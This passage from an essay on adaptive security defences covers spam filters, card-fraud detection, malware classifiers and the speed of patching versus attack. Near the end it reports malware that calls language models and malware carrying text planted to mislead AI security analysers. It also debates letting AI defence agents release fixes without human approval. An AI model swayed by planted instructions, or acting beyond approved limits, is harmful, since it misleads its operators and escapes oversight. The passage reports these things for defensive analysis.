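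Graham guessed that spammers who knew exactly how his filter worked would send a bland sentence and a link, and that mail with so little sales talk would not be profitable. In the mid-2000s, many spammers instead put the sales talk in an image surrounded by harmless text. Retraining filters on words could not help, because the sales talk was no longer in the words they could read. Filter makers had to redesign their filters again, adding software that read the text inside images, and spammers speckled and tilted the lettering to confuse it.

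Google added an artificial neural network to Gmail's filter in July 2015, according to Van Allen's *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (2015). By the end of 2024 it had also added a large language model. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), that model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Google intended the 2015 network especially to catch phishing messages, which pose as mail from a bank or an employer to steal a login. Both additions changed the filter's method, but phishing also changed its task. Graham's filter recognised sales pitches that users found annoying, whereas a phishing message looks like ordinary business mail and can let a thief empty an account. Google now reports spam, phishing and malware as one total.

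### Gmail's 99.9%

Google's current Gmail page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, gives a block rate of more than 99.9% and a volume of nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*, from around 2022, gives the same rate and about 15 billion a day. The 2015 headline also gave 99.9%. If the rate is right, Gmail has had parity for eleven years. Spammers have not given up, though Graham hoped they would once filters were good enough.

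But the 99.9% block rate is a weak measure of Gmail's filtering. Google announced in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox, which matches a 99.9% block rate only if users are sent as much spam as legitimate mail. An overall rate can also hide failures against the most harmful messages. Google's *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways* reports more than 120 million blocked phishing attempts a day, under 1% of everything Gmail blocks. Gmail could miss one phishing message in ten, or about 13 million a day, and still block more than 99.9% of the total, provided it missed little else. Users' reports are a better check. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier.

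Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI writes more than 51% of spam, as Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. According to Hipolito (2025), in *Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds*, their data ran to April 2025, and their detection method treated every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as written by a person. The share was only 14% for emails that impersonate a company's staff or suppliers to obtain money. The share had been rising steadily, so it is probably higher in 2026. Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* adds that spammers seem to use AI to polish their text and to test which wordings get past filters, without changing their tactics. Defenders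 can mostly handle new wordings of old tactics by refitting their filters.

### From payment to alert

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the five layers of control that a card payment passes through, drawing on their industrial partner's system.

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For an online payment this takes a few milliseconds.
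2. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse obvious frauds. A rule might refuse every internet payment on an unsecured website. The system authorises whatever passes.
3. Software then adds facts about the cardholder, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase, and scoring rules rate the payment. A purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95.
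4. A statistical model, trained on past cases, estimates the probability of fraud from all these facts together.
5. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a thief has used.

The hypothetical bank's filter stops a payment before the money moves. The statistical model in this system raises an alert after the payment has gone through, so it can prevent only later fraudulent payments. Investigators can add or remove rules at any time, but nobody can edit the model by hand, and engineers usually retrain it at the end of each day.

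### Late and selective labels

To retrain the model, engineers need to know which payments were fraudulent. Investigators can tell them quickly, but can check only a few cards a day. For all other payments, the bank learns of a fraud only after a customer notices it on a statement and complains, and the bank processes the complaint. If nobody complains within a set time, such as a month, the bank treats the payment as genuine. Unnoticed frauds therefore enter the training data as genuine payments.

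The quick answers have a different fault. Investigators see only the payments that the system flags, so they never see a new kind of fraud that the model rates as harmless. They could learn more by checking some payments at random, but each random check would replace a check on a more suspicious payment, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this impractical.

They tested ways around both problems on more than 75 million online payments from European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, and counted how many of the 100 riskiest cards thieves had used. On the larger set of 54 million payments, with late labels arriving after a week, a model trained on all the labels together found 25 such cards a day. Training one model on the investigators' answers and another on the late labels, then averaging their scores, raised the number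 to 37. A standard correction for unrepresentative samples cut the number found by the model trained on investigators' answers alone from 32 to 26.

Another test used a fifteen-day delay for the late labels. A model that nobody updated found 23 cards, and one retrained every day on late labels alone found 24. Adding the investigators' fresh answers from a hundred phone calls a day raised the figure to 38. Daily retraining therefore helped very little when the only labels were two weeks old.

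### What a faster refit schedule is worth

*Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues, 2021) compares schedules for retraining fraud detection models. The study used about 50 million online payments over 153 days from the payments company Worldline, and assumed that labels arrived after a week. Some schedules trained a fresh model on the latest two months of data, while others kept the old model and continued training it on new data. The ranking score in the table measures how well a model places frauds above genuine payments. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 0.2%.

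| Schedule | Ranking score | Frauds in the top 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.71% | 20.4 |
| Fresh model every 30 days | 6.53% | 20.2 |
| Fresh model every day | 10.03% | 22.8 |
| Continued training every 30 days | 9.70% | 23.3 |
| Continued training every 7 days | 10.29% | 23.0 |
| Continued training every day | 10.20% | 23.2 |

Replacing the model once a month was no better than leaving it unchanged. Continued training was clearly better, but whether it was monthly, weekly or daily hardly mattered. The earlier calculation for the invented bank also gave diminishing returns, though going from eight weeks to one made a much larger difference there. Changing the method helped more than updating more often. Lebichot and colleagues raised the score to 11.6% by combining ten networks trained to make different errors.

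Both studies probably understate the harm of leaving a detection model unchanged, because the thieves in the data had adapted to the detection systems in use at the time, not to the models in the experiments.

Engineers can also redesign a system to depend less on retraining. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes risk profiles that change with each confirmed fraud, so the model's inputs reflect new fraud even before the model is retrained. Tests in a live e-commerce system suggested that models built this way handled drift well.

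### Card losses over ten years

UK Finance's totals for all cards issued in the UK can be used to compare losses with spending over a decade. The last two rows below are calculated from them.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Confirmed cases | 1.82m | 3.78m |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 69% |

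Losses per £100 fell by about a third, so on this measure the banks did more than keep pace with thieves. Thieves succeeded twice as often but took less than half as much each time.

Europe's fraud rate was also stable in 2024, at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank that EBA (2025) summarises. This is far below the British figure because the total includes large transfers between companies as well as card spending. The Paypers reports that losses still rose, from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Losses can grow by a quarter without changing a rate rounded to one digit.

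Better filters and chips in cards are both possible reasons for the British decline. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance attributes the long decline to chips, which are a change to the card's design rather than a system that learns.

Two-factor checks, which require something extra from the customer, such as a one-time passcode sent to her phone, also helped. The EBA considers them effective against the fraud they were designed to stop, and UK Finance credits them with reducing the average loss per case. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) notes that card payments are far less vulnerable with these checks.

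Liability rules work less directly. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, so they gain from every theft they prevent. The refunds themselves don't lower the published losses, which include money that banks later recover.

The ratio may also have fallen because people now use cards for small purchases they once made in cash, which raises total spending without attracting much fraud. The published series don't separate these causes, so they are good evidence that the defences as a whole kept up, but much weaker evidence about the filters. The share of attempted fraud that banks stopped measures filtering more directly, but it depends on how banks count prevented thefts.

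### Where the fraud went

As counterfeiting declined, thieves relied on buying things remotely with stolen card details, which accounted for 71% of British card losses in 2025. Passcodes then made stolen details less useful, so criminals began tricking customers into revealing the codes. UK Finance reports that they often use a code to register the victim's card in a digital wallet.

Other criminals persuade the customer to make the payment herself. Between 2020, the first year with comparable data, and 2025, Britain's annual losses to unauthorised fraud fell by £80 million while losses to authorised fraud rose by £156 million. Payment Expert (2025) puts 2024 losses in the rest of Europe at €2.5 billion on credit transfers and €1.3 billion on cards, with more than half of the transfer fraud involving deceived payers. In most card fraud the thief places the order using stolen details, but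 Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that deceiving the payer was the main type of transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country. Customers bore a substantial share of the losses, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*.

A passcode can't stop these scams, because the customer approves the payment. As with the "safe" account call described earlier, banks had to redefine the task as checking whether someone was deceiving the customer. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* explains that under Britain's refund rules the sending and receiving banks split the cost, up to £85,000 a case. The bank that holds the scammer's account therefore now also has a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money, a task the invented filter's original specification did not include.

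The new task also needs new inputs, because banks see little of a scam before the payment. In UK Finance's data, 66% of authorised fraud cases began online and 17% by phone or text message. Mobile networks have started sending banks warning signals in real time. In a trial with one large online platform, shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

Some of these defences worked, and scammers again switched to other scams. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to publicity and to warnings during payment. Banks also check that the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. This helps when a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, but not when the victim trusts the criminal, as in fake investments, sales and romances. Losses to these scams rose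 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average, usually starting small, so the early ones looked normal.

Authorised fraud through international payments, which Britain's refund rules don't cover, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. More than half of the increase came in 2024, when the rules applied for only the last three months, so they probably don't explain it alone. In the first quarter of 2026, authorised fraud still made up more than two thirds of reported fraud cases in British open banking, where an outside app starts a payment from a customer's account (Open Banking, 2026).

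### Cheap errors and plentiful feedback

Spam and card fraud are well suited to defenders who learn from their mistakes. A missed spam message usually wastes only a moment of the recipient's time, and the average card fraud costs £158, which the bank nearly always refunds. Each fraud also gives the bank a labelled example, and British cardholders supplied 3.8 million of these in 2025.

Investment scams give banks much less to learn from. Banks recorded only 14,893 cases in 2025, with an average loss of about £14,900, and victims can take years to realise what has happened. Losses doubled from £109.4 million in 2020 to £221.5 million in 2025. Losses can fall even when feedback is scarce, however. Scams in which a criminal poses as a company's chief executive were rarer still, with 197 cases averaging just over £28,000, and their losses halved in 2025. A company can stop this kind of scam without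 any training data by phoning the executive before it pays.

Spam filters and payment fraud detection systems adapted through automatic refits, users' reports and engineers' redesigns, and neither required an agent in the strong sense. People also had years to change the definition of the task. Britain lost £2.4 billion to authorised fraud from 2020 to 2024, and compulsory refunds began only in late 2024. A country can absorb losses like these while it debates new rules because they come as hundreds of thousands of separate thefts. A defender who could lose everything in one attack would have neither that time nor earlier cases to learn from.

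## Malware detection, from signatures to behaviour

Antivirus companies have many earlier cases to learn from. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware (malicious software) files a day in 2025, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). But one program that gets through can lock a hospital out of its records, so the companies can't leave a gap open for as long as a bank can tolerate small thefts.

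### Signatures

A signature is a short sequence of bytes found in a known malicious file and, ideally, nowhere else. An analyst studies the file, picks out the sequence and sends it to customers' scanners, which block any file containing it. The scanner's scope is about as narrow as a service's can be, since it only compares files with a list of signatures.

A signature describes a file's contents, but attackers care only about what the program does. Many sequences of bytes can make a computer do the same thing, so an attacker can repackage a program without changing its effects and get a file that the signature list doesn't cover. The security company Arete dates the first malware that altered its own code to the early 1990s.

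Writing signatures also takes work. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each of Microsoft's 4.5 million daily files, the company would need more than 90,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Companies have automated most of this work and sped up delivery. In the early 1990s they mailed signatures to customers on floppy disks, often monthly or quarterly. Internet downloads later allowed weekly, then daily and hourly updates, and many scanners can now check an unfamiliar file with the company's servers and get the latest verdict within minutes. A faulty update can spread just as quickly, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

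Fast delivery of updates doesn't help until someone has recognised the file as malicious. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a variant of a known back door, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. The variant behaved like the original but matched none of its published identifying details. On 28 May 2026, one of the 72 scanners on VirusTotal, a site that checks uploaded files with many companies' products, flagged it as malicious. A week later, 7 of 70 did. The full products may have protected customers better than these figures suggest, because they also watch programs as they run. Still, after a week, most of the scanners lacked an update that takes minutes to deliver.

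### Why no detector is perfect

No improvement in detectors can end this contest completely. Cohen (1984) explained why in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and imagined a detector D that always answers correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "virus", P does nothing, and if D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. Either answer is wrong, so D can't exist. Cohen (1987) published the theory together with experiments in *Computer Viruses*.

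Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other problems in malware analysis, including whether a program will misbehave only when some trigger occurs. Studying a program's behaviour instead of its file contents therefore doesn't avoid the limit.

The result rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector can still catch every virus if it also blocks some harmless software. And for any single program, some detector gives the right answer, if only because its makers listed that program. The next version of D can list P, after which someone can write a new program to defeat that version. The theorem therefore implies that detectors will need endless updates, not that they are certain to be defeated. Later researchers found a harder case, a virus that keeps changing itself so that no error-free detector can recognise all its forms.

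*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. Cohen's proof, like the impossibility theorem on policy regret, applies to both agents and services.

### Watching what a program does

Behavioural detection records what a file does when it runs, such as starting other programs, deleting files or changing system settings, rather than what it looks like. Security software on a computer scores how suspicious these actions are and, if the total passes a threshold, stops the program or cuts the computer off from the network. Analysts can also run an unfamiliar file in a sandbox, an environment isolated to prevent harm, and study the log of its actions.

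Behaviour is a more stable target because attackers need some of it to get what they want. Ransomware can take any name or form, but it still has to encrypt a victim's files in order to demand payment for unlocking them. Redesigning the service to take actions instead of bytes as input therefore made each later refit last longer.

Attackers responded by using legitimate tools already on the machine, a tactic called "living off the land". A program that lets administrators control computers remotely does the same things whoever is using it. Defenders had faced a similar problem in fraud, where thieves with stolen payment histories looked just like the account holders. They again needed new inputs, such as who started the tool, from where, and what happened just before. They also had to judge intentions, which is harder than recognising actions. Even hiding a program's workings is weak evidence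 that it is malicious, because honest software companies do it too.

Saul and colleagues show how a detector can learn which actions matter. They gave sandbox reports to a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the model classified files by itself, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. If one file in a hundred were malicious, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. In one case, the model treated a change to the computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, but 158 of 7,006 harmless files made the same change.

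Saul and colleagues therefore had the model write testable rules for what makes a file suspicious. From 4,307 malicious files it produced 13,998 rules. They discarded every rule that failed to run properly or flagged a harmless file from the same month, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules that detect the same behaviour so that duplicates wouldn't count twice. A file that matches no group passes, one that matches more than six counts as malware, and the model classifies the rest.

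### How quickly detectors go stale

Many companies also use classifiers, models trained on labelled examples of malicious and harmless files. For years, these classifiers looked nearly perfect in published tests. Researchers usually score them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious files that get flagged). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

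In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) found two faults in tests of malware classifiers. Researchers often shuffled files from different dates, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a classifier could train on newer relatives of the test files, which it would not have had in real use. Researchers also tested on collections with far too high a proportion of malware. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.77 if 10% of the apps are malicious, but 0.94 if 90% are.

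Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The DREBIN classifier scored 0.91 on shuffled data, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. MaMaDroid fell from 0.83 to 0.32, although its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99. A neural network did best over the two years, averaging 0.64, though DREBIN beat it in the first few months. Detection may be even harder in real use, because the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus scanners had flagged, about 13% of the archive they drew on.

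One remedy is to let the classifier abstain. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes a system that quarantines files the classifier is likely to misjudge until an expert can examine them. The system measures how unusual a file looks compared with the classifier's training examples. In tests on malware from a five-year period, it did better than earlier methods. It works best on malware that looks new, because a malicious file that closely resembles harmless software would not look unusual. Every quarantined file also takes up an expert's time.

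Retraining also needs experts' labels. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on a year of data and saw its F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Left unchanged for seven years, such a classifier missed 38% of malware on average. They then retrained it each month, after simulated analysts had labelled 200 apps that it was unsure about. Their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of this kind, and wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless apps. It places similar apps close together, so an app from a new family stands out and goes to an analyst.

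Retraining malware detectors without human analysts has worked badly. Chen and colleagues report that DroidEvolver, an earlier system, retrained on its own labels instead of human ones, and its mistakes soon corrupted it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) lists a newer method, MORPH, that also learns from its own labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes a related effort to detect drift without labels, by grouping similar files.

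*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 study, found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining. Tests on *McNdroid* (2026), a collection covering twelve years of Android apps, showed that long-term changes in malware still weaken detectors and challenge methods for adapting them.

Saul and colleagues' behavioural rules may reduce the need for retraining. The researchers trained several detectors on Windows files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on files from the following year. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a conventional classifier that reads file contents.

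| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Conventional classifier, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behavioural rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Over the year, the unchanged classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's stayed at 0.975. On these figures, a frozen service with better inputs did slightly better than one that engineers refitted every month. Part of this advantage may be illusory, because the language model is several years newer than the malware and may have been trained on published analyses of the same families. That would be the kind of foreknowledge that Pendlebury and colleagues warned about. The malware writers also had no chance to adapt to Trident.

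### Malware that consults a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first malware that Google had seen using language models while it ran. PROMPTFLUX could prompt Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, every hour in one version. It was unfinished. Its author had switched off part of the rewriting function, and it could not yet break into a device. Russian state hackers used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It prompted a model to write the commands for collecting a victim's documents instead of carrying them in its own code. QUIETVAULT stole programmers' login credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

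Malware that rewrites itself every hour would make signatures nearly useless, but it threatens behavioural detection much less because each new version still has to do the same things. If malware relies on a company's model, the company can also cut off its access. Google, for example, disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

By May 2026 more malware families were using AI to disguise themselves, though Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls such uses "often experimental". The report's most advanced example is PROMPTSPY, a back door for Android phones. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which returns the next tap or swipe. The malware can therefore adapt during an attack, before any defender could release an update. Google found no apps containing it in its store. Autonomous hacking tools had similar limits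 in November 2026. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports Google's finding that they often left recognisable traces and that some of their attack code failed.

### An analyst that works alone

When automated scanners can't classify a file, companies turn to reverse engineers, experts who work out what a program does from its code. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced Ire, an AI system that does this work without help. Ire first identifies the file type and maps how the file's parts connect. A language model then examines the important functions one by one, choosing analysis tools as it goes, and records each finding in a log that people can audit. A separate check compares the claims in Ire's report with the evidence before Ire labels the file malicious or benign.

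Microsoft published two tests of Ire in August 2025. On a public collection of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify. Precision was 0.89, but recall was only 0.26, and Ire flagged 4% of the harmless files. These rates imply that roughly 2,200 of the files were malicious, and that Ire caught about 580 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a similar system would probably do better now.

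Ire also examined the LOTUSLITE variant that nearly every scanner on VirusTotal had missed. It judged the file malicious in a single run, from the code alone. This is weak evidence of how often Ire succeeds, because it is one success on a file that Microsoft's researchers had picked for behaving like known malware. A Microsoft research manager told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that in other cases the system contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right.

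Ire plans its own investigation, so it resembles an agent more than a signature scanner does. It is still a bounded service in Drexler's sense, because it receives one file, returns one verdict with its evidence, and stops. Like Drexler's translator, it applies broad knowledge to a narrow task. It also has little in common with an agent in the strong sense, since its actions are limited to analysis, its task lasts for one file, and Microsoft decides what counts as malware.

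Microsoft said in 2025 that it would use Ire in Defender, its security software, which protects more than a billion devices. Ire had already built a strong enough case against one piece of malware to justify blocking it automatically. If Ire's verdicts led to blocking without review, a mistake about a popular program could affect a very large number of people, even though Ire's task would be no broader.

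A language model also gives opponents a new target, because it reads text they have written. Google found a malicious program, FRUITSHELL, that contains instructions meant to mislead AI security systems. The LOTUSLITE variant contains a line naming a known hacking group, and Microsoft warns that such a line could bias a model's verdict. Ire's report described the variant's behaviour and did not attribute the program to anyone.

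Microsoft has since announced a system with a much wider scope. *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Project Perception, which combines "red", "blue" and "green" agents to defend computers at machine speed. Blue teams defend the systems that red teams attack. Each agent could have a task as narrow as Ire's, much like the rival services that Drexler recommends. But if together they could find a weakness, write a fix and release it without anyone's approval, they would run the whole updating loop, and the limits on that loop would depend on which changes its owners let it make.

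## Whether attackers now move faster than humans can update

Companies that sell AI defences argue that owners will soon have no time to approve changes. In their view, AI-driven attackers act and adapt within minutes while an update that people must approve takes days, so defenders have to hand control to machines. Aubley (2026) puts this most plainly in the subtitle of *Autonomous AI Defense*, "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". Mike Nichols (2026), who runs the security business of the software company Elastic, warns in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?* against depending entirely on "human-scale review cycles". Trent (2026), in *How AI-Powered Attacks Are Accidentally Making Systems More Secure*, adds that AI attackers "adapt the moment a control changes", but offers no measurements.

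Most of the available measurements also come from companies with something to sell, because government agencies tend to publish deadlines instead of durations.

### The defender's cycle

Defenders usually update by installing a patch, which corrects a flaw in a program. The public CVE list gives each known flaw a number. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter catalogue of flaws with confirmed attacks. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such attacks, keeps a larger catalogue than CISA's.

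1. Notice the intruder. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports on the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Intruders had a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. Spies had 122 days.
2. Diagnose the problem. CISA's guidance gives federal agencies two hours to decide whether a newly catalogued flaw is an emergency, and up to 48 hours to start analysing evidence of a break-in, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. These are targets, and real teams may take longer.
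3. Build the fix. Anthropic listed 1,611 flaws that its AI had found, each with a 90-day deadline. Developers had released 27 patches by 21 July 2026, according to VulnCheck (2026). Most of the deadlines had not yet passed, but more than 150 had.
4. Test the fix. CISA wants agencies to install critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw entering its catalogue, which leaves less than a day for testing.
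5. Approve it. Many organisations change running systems only after a manager signs off, and only at agreed times called change windows. Qualys, which sells automated patching, times diagnosis, testing, approval and installation together. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it.
6. Roll it out everywhere. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. They took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32, and fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, as CyberScoop reports.

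The 9-day and 43-day figures probably differ because Qualys tracks each flaw on each machine, while Verizon counts the days until the flaw is gone from the whole organisation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI flaw-finding, so AI doesn't explain why patching slowed.

The growing amount of work explains more of the backlog. Qualys counted 295.8 million cases of a machine having a catalogued flaw in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. After four weeks, 27% were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organisations closed almost 60% more cases within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, about 343 million compared with 216 million, but the number still open after four weeks more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million.

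Verizon suggests these data may show a speed limit, or "speed of light", for any process that depends on human triage, change windows and approvals. Abbasi concludes that only autonomous patching can close the gap. That conclusion suits Qualys's business, but the backlog does support automating patch installation. A program that installs finished patches overnight, on machines the owner has listed, would still be a bounded service.

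CISA (2026) warned in June that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". It kept people in charge but ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and put off the rest. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw if attackers can reach the machine from outside and automate the whole attack, the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and its technical impact is high enough. For less urgent flaws, they have up to 60 days.

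### From publication to first attack

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers used it. The percentages below come from its counts.

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
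| 32 days to a year after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of flaws attacked within a month of publication hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, even though the median time from publication to first attack fell from 120 days to 80. The median fell mainly because fewer first attacks came more than a year after publication. The share attacked by the day of publication has no clear trend either, since Garrity (2026) reports 23.6% for 2024 in *State of Exploitation 2026*.

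Defenders can rarely patch a flaw before its publication, so they need other protection against the earliest attacks, such as behavioural detection. For the 61% of flaws in the table that were first attacked after more than a month, the main problem is that organisations leave old patches uninstalled. Patching within days instead of weeks would clearly have mattered for the remaining 15%, a share that was only 9% in 2025. These figures count flaws, not victims, and attackers may have started before anyone found evidence.

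Other companies report much faster attacks. Rapid7, which sells security software, found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 may be counting different flaws from VulnCheck, since its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* covers only new and severe ones, 146 in 2025 compared with VulnCheck's 884. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation at about minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, about a week before the patch.

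In the most recent case, attackers moved faster than any of the deadlines. Five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, received CVE numbers on 8 November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers used all five within 24 hours against decoy machines that VulnCheck had set up. CISA's catalogue still contained none of OpenEMR's flaws on 4 December, so an organisation that relied on it would have had no warning.

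### Twice as many flaws

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while a separate count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing backlogs and the growth of software.

For every 1,000 flaws published in 2026, VulnCheck has added about 14 to its catalogue of exploited flaws, many of them published in earlier years. This 1.4% ratio is a weak measure of what attackers can do, because it falls whenever more organisations start issuing CVE numbers, as the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock notes. Attacks also increase if the ratio holds steady while the number of published flaws grows. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted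 both the same way, the monthly rate more than doubled after June, from about 80 to nearly 200. Additions to CISA's catalogue rose less, by 37% over a year in which published flaws rose by 105%, according to Cisco research reported by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

Flaws found by AI don't seem unusually dangerous. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. But developers can't fix these flaws as fast as AI finds them. By November, VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list counted 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to developers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). In October, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began asking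 for reports of minor flaws in public instead of in private, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Approval by the user's organisation doesn't add to this delay, because there is no patch to approve yet.

### From first entry to spread

Once inside a network, attackers move in minutes. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, measures the time between an intruder's first entry and their reaching another machine. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reports CrowdStrike's average as 29 minutes and its fastest case as 27 seconds.

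Some criminals break into systems and then pass their access to another group, often one that uses ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. They are faster because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so nobody has to make a decision in those 22 seconds.

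No manager can approve a response in that time either, so the response has to be ready beforehand, as Drexler recommends for fast tactical decisions. For example, a standing rule could disconnect any machine that starts encrypting large numbers of files.

### Fast attacks before AI

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejects the whole argument about machine speed in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), pointing out that attacks have run automatically for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins says WannaCry could have infected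 hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

He also thinks most criminals have little use for generative AI, because they can buy better tools ready-made. He argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are old and need no AI, including dividing a network into separate parts, changing passwords and keys regularly, and quarantining suspicious machines automatically. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, likewise recommends several layers of defence and well-built software.

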